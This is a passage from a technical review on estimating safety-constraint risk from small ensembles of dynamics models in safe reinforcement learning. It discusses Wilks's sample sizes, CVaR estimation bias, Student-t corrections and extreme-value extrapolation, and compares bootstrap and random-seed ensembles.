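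Prior knowledge about the policies can also help interpret a clean result. Suppose that half the policies that reach this test have a risk of 1% and the other half a risk of 20%. Passing under five members raises the probability that a policy belongs to the safer half from 50% to 74%, and passing under ten raises it to 89%. But these figures depend on the assumed mix of policies, which five members are too few to check.

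Small ensembles are more useful for rejecting policies than for approving them. If the risk is 5% or less, at most 2.3% of five-member ensembles will have two or more members that violate the limit, so two violations are good evidence that the risk is above 5%. No result from five members can show with similar confidence that the risk is below 5%. A single violation leaves the risk very uncertain, with one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds of 1% and 66%.

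The same arithmetic applies to the number of runs in an experiment. Vignola and colleagues report no violations in five training runs of their method on a pendulum task. If the runs are independent, the probability of a violation in another run could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

### Wilks's sample sizes

Some algorithms use the worst member as a cautious estimate of a high quantile, but this estimate is often too low. The worst member lies below the true 95% quantile if all $M$ members do, and each does so with probability 0.95. The estimate is therefore too low with probability $0.95^M$, which is 77% for five members and 60% for ten.

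For a quantile at level $\gamma$ and a required confidence $\beta$, the condition is

$$1-\gamma^M\ge\beta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M\ge\frac{\log(1-\beta)}{\log\gamma}.$$

With the quantile and the confidence level both at 95%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the ensemble needs at least 59 members. The 99% quantile at 95% confidence needs 299. This is the simplest case of Wilks's formula, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, who worked on such sample sizes in the early 1940s. It holds for independent draws from any continuous distribution. The same counts apply when no member violates the limit. If none of 59 members does, the 95% upper bound on the risk is just under 5%.

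Nuclear engineers rely on this formula because they, too, can run only a limited number of simulations. They draw the uncertain inputs of an accident simulation at random, run the simulation once for each draw and compare the largest result, such as the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel, with a safety limit. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced the formula to the field in the early 1990s. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* describes its use in ASTRUM, a method from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse that engineers have applied to large-break loss-of-coolant accidents at many operating plants. The usual standard in this field is 95% confidence in a bound on the 95% quantile, which requires at least 59 runs, about 12 times the size of a typical ensemble.

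Even with that many draws, the largest value varies widely. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005), Pál and Makai drew 58 values (the formula gives 58.4, which they rounded down) from a skewed distribution whose 95% quantile was 27.7, then repeated this 1,000 times. The largest value exceeded the quantile in 949 repeats, almost exactly as predicted, but it ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. It was 45 in their original sample and higher than that in 224 of the repeats. Pál and Makai consider this variation a serious weakness, and *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) concludes that the method is neither repeatable nor objective.

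The formula can still be correct despite this criticism, because Wilks's result guarantees only that the largest value will usually exceed the quantile, as it did in the experiment. The variation matters when it decides whether a policy passes or fails. In the running example (mean 20, standard deviation 3, limit 25), the policy's risk is 4.8%, and an ensemble of five has a 78% chance of passing it. Two engineers who each train their own ensemble would reach opposite verdicts about a third of the time.

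A test with 59 draws is also strict. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tested Wilks's method on distributions whose quantiles could be calculated. For a standard normal distribution, the true 95% quantile is 1.645, and the estimate from 59 draws was 2.313, or 41% too high. In the running example, an excess of this size would put the worst of 59 members at 26.9, compared with a true quantile of 24.9. The policy satisfies the 5% tolerance but passes under all 59 members only 6% of the time. Even a policy with a 1% risk fails this test 45% of the time.

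With more draws, a test can allow a few violations. Pál and Makai recommend counting how many draws meet the limit instead of looking only at the largest one. By the binomial formula, 93 draws with at most one violation, or 124 with at most two, support the same claim as 59 with none. A policy with a 1% risk passes these larger tests 76% and 87% of the time, compared with 55% for the 59-draw test. The extra draws therefore make the engineer less likely to reject a safe policy, without reducing confidence in the policies that pass.

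### Treating the true dynamics as one more draw

The worst-member rule needs fewer draws to bound the true cost than to bound the quantile. As explained above, the true cost exceeds the worst member with probability $1/(M+1)$, so 19 members are enough to bring that probability down to 5%, and 99 to bring it down to 1%. Both counts are about a third of Wilks's.

They are lower because $1/(M+1)$ is an average over ensembles. Let $L$ be the share of the plausible dynamics under which the policy costs no more than it does under the worst member. This share differs from one ensemble to the next. It is at most $x$ only if all $M$ members fall in the cheapest fraction $x$ of the dynamics, so

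$$\Pr(L\le x)=x^M.$$

This is the Beta$(M,1)$ distribution, and its mean is $M/(M+1)$. With 19 members the mean is 95%, but $L$ is below 95% in 38% of ensembles and below 85% in one out of 20. The mean is still 95% because $L$ is close to 100% in other ensembles. Wilks's formula instead requires $L$ to reach 95% in at least 95% of ensembles.

| Members | Average share $L$ | Share that 95% of ensembles reach | Chance that the worst member exceeds the 95% quantile |
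|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | 54.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 74.1% | 40.1% |
| 19 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 62.3% |
| 30 | 96.8% | 90.5% | 78.5% |
| 59 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 99 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| 299 | 99.7% | 99.0% | Over 99.9% |

The same distinction arises in conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's errors on held-out calibration data to put intervals around its new predictions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the intervals have the target coverage on average over calibration sets, but that coverage varies from one set to another. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits Vovk (2012) with showing that the coverage for a given set follows a Beta distribution. For $n$ calibration points and a target of $1-\alpha$, *Theoretical Foundations of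 Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of this distribution as $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. With a target of 95%, the standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points for 19 calibration points and 0.7 points for 999.

In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) object that the average guarantee gives little information about the one predictor an engineer will use, and they propose a guarantee for individual predictors instead. Five draws are too few even for the average guarantee. The standard conformal rule sorts the $n$ values in ascending order and uses the one at rank $\lceil0.95(n+1)\rceil$ as a 95% bound. With $n=5$ that rank is 6, but there are only five values.

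The number of ensemble members needed depends on the claim. If a company trains a separate ensemble of 19 for each of many different systems and treats the worst member's cost as an upper bound, the true cost will exceed the bound in about 5% of the systems. The average failure rate is the relevant figure for that purpose. A claim that one particular policy has a risk below 5% requires 59 members, because it depends on the one ensemble that the engineer happened to get. With 59 members, the average failure rate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%.

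Small ensembles look better if a failure is counted only when a policy passes under every member and then exceeds the limit under the true dynamics. For a fixed policy, this has probability $p(1-p)^M$, which is largest at $p=1/(M+1)$. The maximum is 6.7% for five members and drops below 5% with seven. It is this low mainly because the test rejects most risky policies. With five members, a policy with a risk of 1 in 6 passes 40% of the time, but passing doesn't reduce its risk. If the engineer replaces each rejected policy with another of the same risk, one will eventually pass, and it will have a 17% chance of exceeding the limit.

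All these averages assume that the true dynamics come from the same distribution as the members. If the posterior is wrong, the true cost can lie above all the members far more often than $1/(M+1)$. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by treating the true dynamics as one fixed function with a known bound on its irregularity. The large sample sizes in Vignola and colleagues' safety theorem come from its result. A single draw from a Gaussian-process posterior lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true function everywhere with probability at least $e^{-(C+\phi)}$, where $C$ limits how far the truth can be from the posterior mean and $\phi$ increases as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The required number of draws then follows from Wilks's formula with $\gamma=1-e^{-(C+\phi)}$ and $1-\beta=\delta/2$,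 where $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of failure. The other half of $\delta$ covers the possibility that $C$ is too small.

The same formula applies to both problems because each concerns the chance of at least one hit in a series of independent draws. A hit for Wilks is any draw from the worst 5% of the distribution, while for Prajapat and colleagues it is a draw that matches one particular function everywhere, which is usually much rarer. With $\delta=5\%$, an exponent $C+\phi$ of 3 requires 73 draws, and an exponent of 10 requires about 81,000. Prajapat and colleagues assume a known bound on the irregularity of the true dynamics instead of a correct posterior, and the engineer has to justify that assumption too.

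### The worst-member rule gets stricter as the ensemble grows

The tail level of the worst member depends on $M$, so the worst member does not converge to a fixed quantile as members are added. In the running example, it averages 23.5 with five members, 24.6 with ten, 26.1 with 30 and 27.5 with 100. This average eventually exceeds the 95% quantile, which stays at 24.9, and keeps rising because a normal distribution has no upper bound. With a limit of 25, the policy passes 78% of the time with five members, 61% with ten, 23% with 30 and less than 1% with 100, although its risk is 4.8% in every case.

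Vignola and colleagues apply the rule in their experiments to 30 samples with Gaussian-process models and to five with neural networks. They chose 30 to match the amount of computation in an earlier algorithm, and they found five sufficient to capture uncertainty in the neural-network version. They describe that version as a heuristic that their theorems do not cover. If the samples were independent draws from a correct posterior, the rule would correspond to an average level of 97% with 30 models and 83% with five. This comparison favors the larger set, because the main Gaussian-process experiments redraw the dynamics at every step, as TS1 does, so their 30 samples are not 30 fixed candidates for the true dynamics.

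In their theory, a larger $M$ need not make the algorithm more cautious overall. The algorithm lowers the cost limit by a safety margin proportional to $\varepsilon$, the distance between the true dynamics and the closest sample. More samples allow a smaller $\varepsilon$ and therefore a smaller margin, which offsets some of the added strictness. Algorithms that apply the worst-member rule without such a margin don't get this offset.

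An engineer can estimate the 95% quantile more precisely by enlarging the ensemble and raising the rank in proportion, for instance from the 95th of 100 costs in ascending order to the 950th of 1,000. The estimate converges to the true quantile, but slowly. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* describes such estimates as very imprecise below about 100 observations, especially for quantiles above 95%.

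Even 100 draws can leave a wide confidence interval for a quantile. Pál and Makai drew four samples of 100 from their skewed distribution and used the 91st-smallest and largest values in each sample as a 95% confidence interval for the quantile. All four intervals contained the true value of 27.7, but one ran from 22.7 to 33.3 and another from 23.3 to 53.1. They note that with a safety limit of 40, three of the samples would count as safe and the fourth would not, although all four came from the same distribution.

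## Estimating CVaR and filling in the tail with an assumed distribution

CVaR depends on how high the costs in the tail are, but an ensemble of five or ten models usually contains none from the worst 5% of the plausible dynamics. An engineer can use the worst member as a substitute, or assume a shape for the distribution and calculate the tail from it.

### The sample CVaR is usually too low

The sample CVaR is the worst member's cost for ensembles of up to 20 members at the 95% level, and up to 100 members at the 99% level.

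In the running example (mean 20, standard deviation 3), the true CVaR is 26.2, but the sample CVaR averages only 23.5 with five members, 24.6 with ten and 25.6 with twenty. With five members, it is too low in 91% of ensembles. If the limit is 25, the policy should fail a CVaR constraint, but it passes in 78% of five-member ensembles. Raising the CVaR level widens the gap. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) points out that CVaR approaches the largest possible cost as the level approaches 100%. At 99%, the true CVaR is 28.0, while the sample CVaR from five members still averages 23.5.

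This downward bias can also occur with other distributions. The standard formula defines CVaR as a minimum over $u$, and the sample version replaces the expectation in it with an average over the members. For any fixed $u$, that average is unbiased. But the estimate uses whichever $u$ gives the lowest value in the sample, so on average it is at or below the true CVaR.

The bias can matter even with 100 draws. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) run each trained policy for 100 test episodes and average the costs of the ten worst. Their example is a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten, so its mean is 10 and its CVaR at 90% is 100. If each episode independently has a 10% chance of costing 100, their estimate is only 88 on average, because having fewer than ten bad episodes lowers it and having more than ten cannot raise it above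 100.

One of the training methods Tetteh and Fleming test adjusts its safety penalty using the ten most recent episodes. In one variant, the adjustment depends on the sample CVaR at 90%, which for ten episodes is just the highest episode cost. The method failed to bring the tail within the limit on a navigation task with many hazards. Three other families of methods also failed, and Tetteh and Fleming do not isolate the cause.

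### A bound that requires 600 members

If costs have a known maximum $b$, it is possible to bound CVaR without assuming a shape. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) restates such a bound from Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019). Sort the members' costs as $Z_1\le\dots\le Z_M$ and set $Z_{M+1}=b$. With probability $1-\delta$, the share of members at or below any given cost overstates the true share by at most

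$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

The worst distribution consistent with this takes a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from the lowest costs and puts it at $b$. Its CVaR gives the bound

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le b-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(Z_{i+1}-Z_i)\left(\frac iM-\varepsilon-\alpha\right)^+.$$

At 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 55 percentage points for five members and 39 for ten. For CVaR at 95%, every term in the sum is zero unless $\varepsilon$ is below five points, so with five or ten members the bound is $b$ whatever their costs are. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, a robot can incur a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps, so $b$ is 1,000, and the limit is 25. Five members with costs near zero would still give an upper bound of 1,000. The bound first drops below $b$ at 600 members for CVaR at 95%, and at about 15,000 for CVaR at 99%.

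*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a sharper inequality, in which CVaR itself replaces the range of the variable. This helps when the tail lies far below the maximum. But no distribution-free bound is useful with only five ensemble members. Suppose that 5% of the plausible dynamics have cost $b$, so that the true CVaR at 95% is also $b$. About 77% of five-member ensembles contain none of these dynamics. A bound that may fail in only 5% of ensembles must therefore equal $b$ in most of the ensembles where every member looks safe.

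If there is no known maximum, the engineer has to assume some other limit on the tail. The proof in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) uses a parameter $\sigma$ that limits how heavy the tail can be, but five draws are too few to check a chosen value of $\sigma$.

### What the normal formula measures in safe RL

The usual way out is to assume a normal distribution, whose tail follows from its mean and standard deviation:

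$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu+\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal quantile (1.645 at 95%) and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The factor in front of $\sigma$ is 2.06 at 95% and 2.67 at 99%.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, built a safe RL algorithm on this formula because estimating CVaR by simulating long episodes was too expensive. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, has a safety critic made of two networks. One estimates the expected future cost $Q$ from a given state and action, and the other estimates its variance $V$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, their equation for the variance simplifies to

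$$V(s,a)=\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(s',a')]+\mathrm{Var}[Q(s',a')]\Big).$$

The first term is the variance that will remain after the next step. The second comes from not knowing which state $s'$ and action $a'$ will follow.

$V$ measures the spread of cost returns under one set of dynamics. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) attributes this spread to aleatoric uncertainty and the policy's own randomness. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) applies the same formula to the same kind of spread. Both algorithms can learn $V$ from thousands of recorded transitions. The formula has no term for disagreement between models, so even a perfect estimate of $V$ could leave out the uncertainty about the parcel's weight.

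To cover that uncertainty, an engineer can put the mean and standard deviation of the members' expected costs into the formula. If those costs are normally distributed, this removes most of the bias. With five members, the fitted CVaR in the running example averages 25.8, compared with 23.5 for the sample CVaR and 26.2 for the true value. But the fitted CVaR varies more from one ensemble to the next, with a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 2.0, mainly because the spread is hard to estimate from five draws.

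### How wrong the spread can be

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the members' costs, calculated by dividing by $M-1$. For normal draws, $(M-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom, so the 95% confidence interval for the true $\sigma$ runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times $s$ with five members, and from 0.69 to 1.83 times $s$ with ten.

Suppose the members' mean is 20 and their sample standard deviation $s$ is 3. With five members, the sample is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6. The corresponding CVaR at 95% ranges from 23.7 to 37.8, even if the mean is exactly right. With ten members, the range is still 24.3 to 31.3.

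Heavier tails make the estimate less reliable. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, a study of weather forecasts, give the standard formula for the sampling variance of $s^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2)=\frac1M\left(\mu_4-\frac{M-3}{M-1}\sigma^4\right),$$

where $\mu_4$ is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean. For five normal draws, the standard error of $s^2$ is 71% of the true variance. For an exponential distribution, which is skewed and has a heavier tail, it is 130%.

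Dividing by $M$ instead of $M-1$ underestimates the variance on average. The deviations are measured from the members' own mean, which minimizes the sum of their squares, so this sum is smaller than it would be around the true mean. Dividing it by $M$ gives on average only $(M-1)/M$ of the true variance, which is 80% with five members and 90% with ten. The usual formula for the epistemic variance of a probabilistic ensemble divides by $M$. This is correct for the spread of the $M$ networks themselves, but too small as an estimate of the variance of the posterior they are drawn from. With five members, the resulting standard deviation is 11% smaller than $s$.

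### The Student-t correction

It is possible to allow for the uncertain spread exactly, as long as the normal assumption holds. Suppose that the members' costs and the true cost $C^*$ are independent draws from one normal distribution, and let $\bar C$ be the members' mean. The difference $C^*-\bar C$ has variance $\sigma^2$ from the true cost and $\sigma^2/M$ from the error in the mean. Replacing the unknown $\sigma$ with $s$ changes the normal distribution into Student's t:

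$$\frac{C^*-\bar C}{s\sqrt{1+1/M}}\sim t_{M-1}.$$

The true cost therefore stays below

$$\bar C+t_{\gamma,M-1}\sqrt{1+\frac1M}\;s$$

with probability $\gamma$, where $t_{\gamma,M-1}$ is the quantile of the t distribution at level $\gamma$. For five members and 95%, the multiplier of $s$ is $2.132\times1.095=2.34$. The cheap bootstrap, which builds confidence intervals from a few resampled datasets, also uses a t distribution to allow for a poorly estimated spread.

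| Target | Exact mean and spread | Ten members | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% bound on the true cost | 1.645 | 1.92 | 2.34 |
| 99% bound on the true cost | 2.33 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| CVaR at 95% | 2.06 | 2.57 | 3.51 |
| CVaR at 99% | 2.67 | 3.63 | 5.72 |
| Bound that reaches the 95% quantile in 95% of ensembles | 1.645 | 2.91 | 4.20 |

Each CVaR multiplier is the average of the worst 5% or 1% of the same t distribution. These multipliers are much larger than those from a normal distribution because the t distribution has heavier tails, which allow for the possibility that $s$ is far too small.

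Without the correction, the stated levels are wrong. With five members, a multiplier of 1.645 gives a bound that the true cost exceeds 10.4% of the time instead of 5%. Dividing by $M$ as well raises this to 12.5%. The relative error is larger further into the tail, where a nominal 99% bound with a multiplier of 2.33 fails about 5% of the time instead of 1%.

The corrected levels are averages over ensembles, like the $M/(M+1)$ level of the worst-member rule. The claim in the last row of the table is stronger, and Wilks's formula needs 59 members to support it. Five members are enough here only because the normal assumption replaces the information that the other 54 draws would have provided.

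The t correction leads to a more cautious policy. In the earlier example, the five members have costs of 16, 19, 20, 21 and 24, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2.9. The uncorrected 95% bound is 24.8, which is within a limit of 25. The corrected bound is 26.8, which exceeds the limit, and the corrected 99% bound is 32.0. If the spread stays at 3, an engineer who knows it exactly can accept a policy with a mean cost of up to 20.1 at the 95% level. With five members and the t correction, the mean has to fall to 18.4 for the average bound to meet the limit. At the 99% level, it has to fall from 18.0 to 13.4. A larger ensemble would make much of this caution unnecessary.

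### Crashes and skewed costs

The correction accounts for errors in the mean and standard deviation, but not in the shape of the distribution. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the mean and standard deviation are exact but the assumed shape is wrong. The cost is zero in 90% of cases and 100 in the rest, which gives a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The normal formula gives a 95% CVaR of 72, while the true value is 100. For an exponential distribution with mean 10, the formula gives 31, while the true value is 40.

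Yang and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper with a toy problem in which a spy collects information and leaves traces, which count as costs. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is roughly normally distributed. In the other, the game ends after five missions for spies who have gathered too little information, which gives the cost distribution two peaks. They ran each trained policy for 10,000 episodes. The normal formula kept the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes within the limit in the single-peaked version but not in the two-peaked one, where the violations grew as the constraint covered a smaller part of the tail.

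*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) argues that the thin tail of a normal distribution is not a serious restriction for its critic, because the penalty for a collision is bounded. It also notes that the normal assumption applies to the returns from one state and action, not to a whole population of episodes. The bounded penalty is weak support, because costs in the example above never exceed 100 and the formula's estimate is still 28 too low.

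Benchmark results suggest that strongly skewed costs are common. Tetteh and Fleming report that, on one navigation task, policies trained with a standard algorithm had a mean episode cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but a CVaR at 90% of 139. The worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost. A normal distribution with the same mean and CVaR would need a standard deviation of 68 and would assign negative costs to 39% of episodes, although costs cannot be negative. These figures describe variation between episodes. Expected costs under different plausible dynamics may be less skewed because each is already an average, but a crash that happens only under some dynamics would still skew them.

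The two peaks can also come from the dynamics. Suppose a policy has zero cost under 90% of the plausible dynamics and crashes under the other 10%, at a cost of 100. In 59% of ensembles of five, no member crashes. The mean and $s$ are then both zero, so the bound is zero for any multiplier. In another 33%, exactly one member crashes, so the mean is 20 and $s$ is 44.7. The corrected 95% bound is then 124 and the 99% bound is 204, although no cost can exceed 100. The correct 95% quantile is 100, so the estimated bound is usually either far too low or higher than the worst possible cost.

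Yang and colleagues handle two-peaked returns with a critic that learns the quantiles directly instead of assuming a shape. It met the constraint in both versions of the spy problem. But errors in the quantiles grow in the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that if the root-mean-square error across all quantiles is $\eta$, the error in CVaR can reach $\eta/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, which is 4.5 times $\eta$ at 95% and ten times $\eta$ at 99%. A quantile critic also needs many observed returns, and the ensemble provides only five for the distribution across dynamics.

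### Extrapolating from the edge of the sample

Extreme-value theory makes a weaker assumption than normality. It models only the tail, starting from a threshold $u$. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) showed that, for a wide class of distributions, the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(C-u>y\mid C>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

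The scale $\beta$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail falls off. A negative $\xi$ means that costs have an upper limit, and a positive one means that the tail is heavy. After estimating $\beta$ and $\xi$, one can calculate quantiles beyond the largest observed cost.

The fit uses only the draws above the threshold, and the theorem requires that threshold to be high. If $u$ is the 90% quantile, an ensemble of five has on average half a member above it, and getting 50 excesses would take about 500 members. With the threshold at the 80% quantile, five excesses would still take about 25 members, and five are too few to estimate the shape $\xi$ well. The large-sample standard error of $\xi$ is $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ excesses, or about 0.45 when $\xi$ is zero and $k$ is five. Varying $\xi$ by one standard error either side of zero moves the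 estimated distance from the 80% to the 99% quantile between $1.6\beta$ and $6.3\beta$, and $\beta$ is uncertain too. No choice of threshold helps if there is a separate cluster of crashes with costs higher than any observed.

Researchers in quantile-constrained RL, which limits a quantile of the cost return directly, have extrapolated with large-deviation theory instead. Its basic result, Cramér's theorem, concerns sums of many independent terms. If an episode's cost is the sum of $T$ independent step costs with the same distribution, the probability that the average step cost exceeds a level $x$ above its mean is roughly

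$$e^{-T\,I(x)},\qquad I(x)=\sup_\lambda\left\{\lambda x-\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda c}\big]\right\}.$$

The probability therefore falls exponentially, and one can estimate the rate of decline from frequent violations and extrapolate it to rare ones. Suppose that 20% of episodes have a cost above 20 and 4% have a cost above 30. The probability falls by a factor of five for every ten units, so about 0.8% of episodes should have a cost above 40.

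With thousands of simulated episodes from one model, both starting frequencies are easy to estimate. With five members, the only possible frequencies are multiples of 20%, and if one member exceeds 20 and none exceeds 30, the estimated rate of decay is infinite. More members would solve that problem, but a more basic one would remain, because the theorem relies on independent deviations partly cancelling over an episode, and a persistent error such as a wrong parcel weight does not cancel. Large-deviation theory can therefore justify an exponential tail for the noise within a model, but it gives no reason to expect one across models.

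### How small ensembles blur differences in risk

Weather services also estimate probabilities from small ensembles, and they can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. A common check plots the observed frequency of an event against its forecast probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points should lie on a line with a slope of 1. Spaeth and Roberts show that a finite ensemble flattens this line even if every member is an independent draw from the right distribution.

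The cause is the noise in the estimated probability. Let $\pi$ be the probability that an infinitely large ensemble would give, which varies from case to case. An ensemble of $M$ members estimates it with variance $\pi(1-\pi)/M$, and the expected slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)+\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]/M}.$$

Cases with a high forecast probability include many in which the noise happened to be positive, so the event occurs less often than forecast. The reverse is true of low forecasts.

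Spaeth and Roberts applied this to temperature forecasts four weeks ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. With ten members, the slope for the middle third of the temperature range was only 0.128, but this matched the slope they calculated from the ensemble data assuming perfect reliability, so the low value was not evidence of a defect. In a smaller set of forecasts with only 20 start dates, going from ten members to 100 raised the slope from 0.11 to about 0.70. With ten members, 90% of the forecast probabilities lay between 10% and 60%, but the events occurred only 27% to 34% of the time.

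Their correction replaces the ideal slope of 1 with the slope that a perfectly reliable ensemble of the same size would have, so that forecasters don't mistake sampling noise for a faulty model. The individual probabilities remain as noisy as before.

By the same formula, five members do a poor job of separating safe policies from risky ones. Suppose the risks of an engineer's candidate policies average 5%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The slope of the regression line is then 0.09 with five members, 0.16 with ten and 0.66 with 100. If one member in five violates the limit, the estimated risk is 20%, but the line puts the policy's expected risk at 6.3%. If none of the five does, the line puts it at 4.6%.

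Spaeth and Roberts find the same flattening when they compare ensemble spread with forecast error. Errors tend to be larger than expected from the spread when the spread is unusually small. A normal or Student-t bound is therefore likely to be too low for the policies on which the members happen to agree most closely. The t correction gives the right failure rate on average across ensembles, but not among those with a small $s$.

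All these calculations still assume independent draws from the correct distribution. Spaeth and Roberts left an eleventh member, the unperturbed control run, out of the ten-member forecasts because the weather centre produces it differently and it is not statistically interchangeable with the others. Neural networks trained on the same data may also violate this assumption.

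## Bootstrap samples and random seeds as sources of difference between models

Five separately trained neural networks differ because something varied between their training runs, and the spread of their predicted costs can reflect only what varied. The networks are not independent draws from the posterior.

### What changes from one network to the next

In a bootstrap ensemble, such as the one in PETS, each member trains on its own sample of $N$ transitions, drawn with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. A given transition is missing from a member's sample with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which is close to $e^{-1}$, or 37%, when $N$ is large. Each member therefore trains on about 63% of the distinct transitions. The differences between samples approximate the differences between datasets the engineer might have collected.

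Bootstrapping can be informative about rare events. If the data contain two near-collisions, a resample misses both with probability 13.5%, so in about half of all five-member ensembles at least one member trains without any near-collision. Comparing the members then gives some idea of how much the predicted risk depends on those two records. But no resample can include a hazard that never occurred during data collection.

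The engineer must also choose whether to resample single transitions or whole flights. Flights are the better unit because transitions from the same flight share the same weather and the same parcel, and resampling them individually tends to understate the uncertainty. For example, a single flight in gusty weather may contribute 200 transitions. If the engineer draws transitions individually, practically every resample contains around 126 of the 200, so every member learns from that flight. If the engineer draws whole flights, 37% of the resamples leave it out.

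A random-seed ensemble keeps the data fixed and varies the initial weights and the order of the training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this as a simple way to estimate uncertainty and recommended a default of five members. The method works only because training a neural network can end at many different solutions. Ordinary linear regression has a single best fit, so a seed ensemble would show no disagreement even with only ten data points. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, cite Fort and colleagues' (2019) explanation that seed ensembles succeed because their members can settle in different local minima of the training loss, while an approximate Bayesian method may explore only one.

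Randomised prior functions, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2018, add a further source of variation. Each member is the sum of a trainable network $g_m$ and a second network $p_m$ whose random weights never change:

$$f_m(x)=g_m(x)+\kappa\,p_m(x).$$

Training adjusts $g_m$ so that the sum fits the data. Where data are plentiful, $g_m$ learns to cancel the random part. Far from the data, training does not enforce this cancellation, and the members disagree because each has a different $p_m$. The engineer chooses the scale $\kappa$. If $g_m$ stays roughly the same far from the data, doubling $\kappa$ doubles the disagreement there and therefore the distance between the average cost and any tail estimate. As with any Bayesian prior, the result in poorly covered states depends on an assumption that cannot be checked against the data.

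### Whether the bootstrap improves on seeds alone

In early experiments, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that varying the random seed, which changes the initialisation and the shuffling of the data, was enough for good performance, and that the bootstrap made results worse. They point out that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and a network usually improves with more data. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, also saw accuracy fall when they added resampling to ensembles that classify images and text.

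Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, also found no improvement from adding the bootstrap when they trained ten networks to estimate the strength of gravity from simulated pendulum measurements. With 90,000 training examples and only 13 inputs, though, we would expect little uncertainty from a shortage of data, so the bootstrap had little to capture. Their tests outside the training range matter more for safety. They trained the networks on values of gravity between 5 and 15 metres per second squared and arm lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. When the test pendulums fell outside those ranges, the ensemble's uncertainty did not grow enough, and neither did the uncertainty from the two other methods they tried.

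Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between random seeds and bootstrap samples because it measures the ensemble's average prediction, while a tail estimate needs the right spread of predictions across members. Replacing bootstrap samples with different seeds can make the average more accurate but leave out part of the uncertainty.

Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, tested dynamics models for RL more directly. Their ensembles had 100 members, each with its own bootstrap sample and seed, and predicted which of two policies would collect more reward over the next 10 to 50 steps. Confidence in an answer was the share of members that agreed with the majority. An ensemble does well on this test if its wrong answers are the ones with low confidence. In most cases, however, more than half of the questions received the highest level of agreement, so the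 vote could not rank those answers by reliability.

Koul and colleagues then added randomised priors. Their main score is the error rate averaged over all possible confidence thresholds, so lower is better. With the priors, it rose from 0.219 to 0.236 for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah and from 0.141 to 0.145 for a one-legged hopper, but fell from 0.068 to 0.057 for a two-legged walker. They describe the changes as statistically insignificant. Their 95% intervals with and without the priors don't overlap for the runner or the walker, but the score got worse for the runner and better for the walker, so the experiment gives no general reason to add the priors. The proportion of wrong answers for the runner was 37% with or without them.

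### How much disagreement comes from the seeds

A more recent analysis separates the two sources of variation. The networks in Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are classifiers, which output a probability for each class. Disagreement between $M$ such networks can be measured by mutual information,

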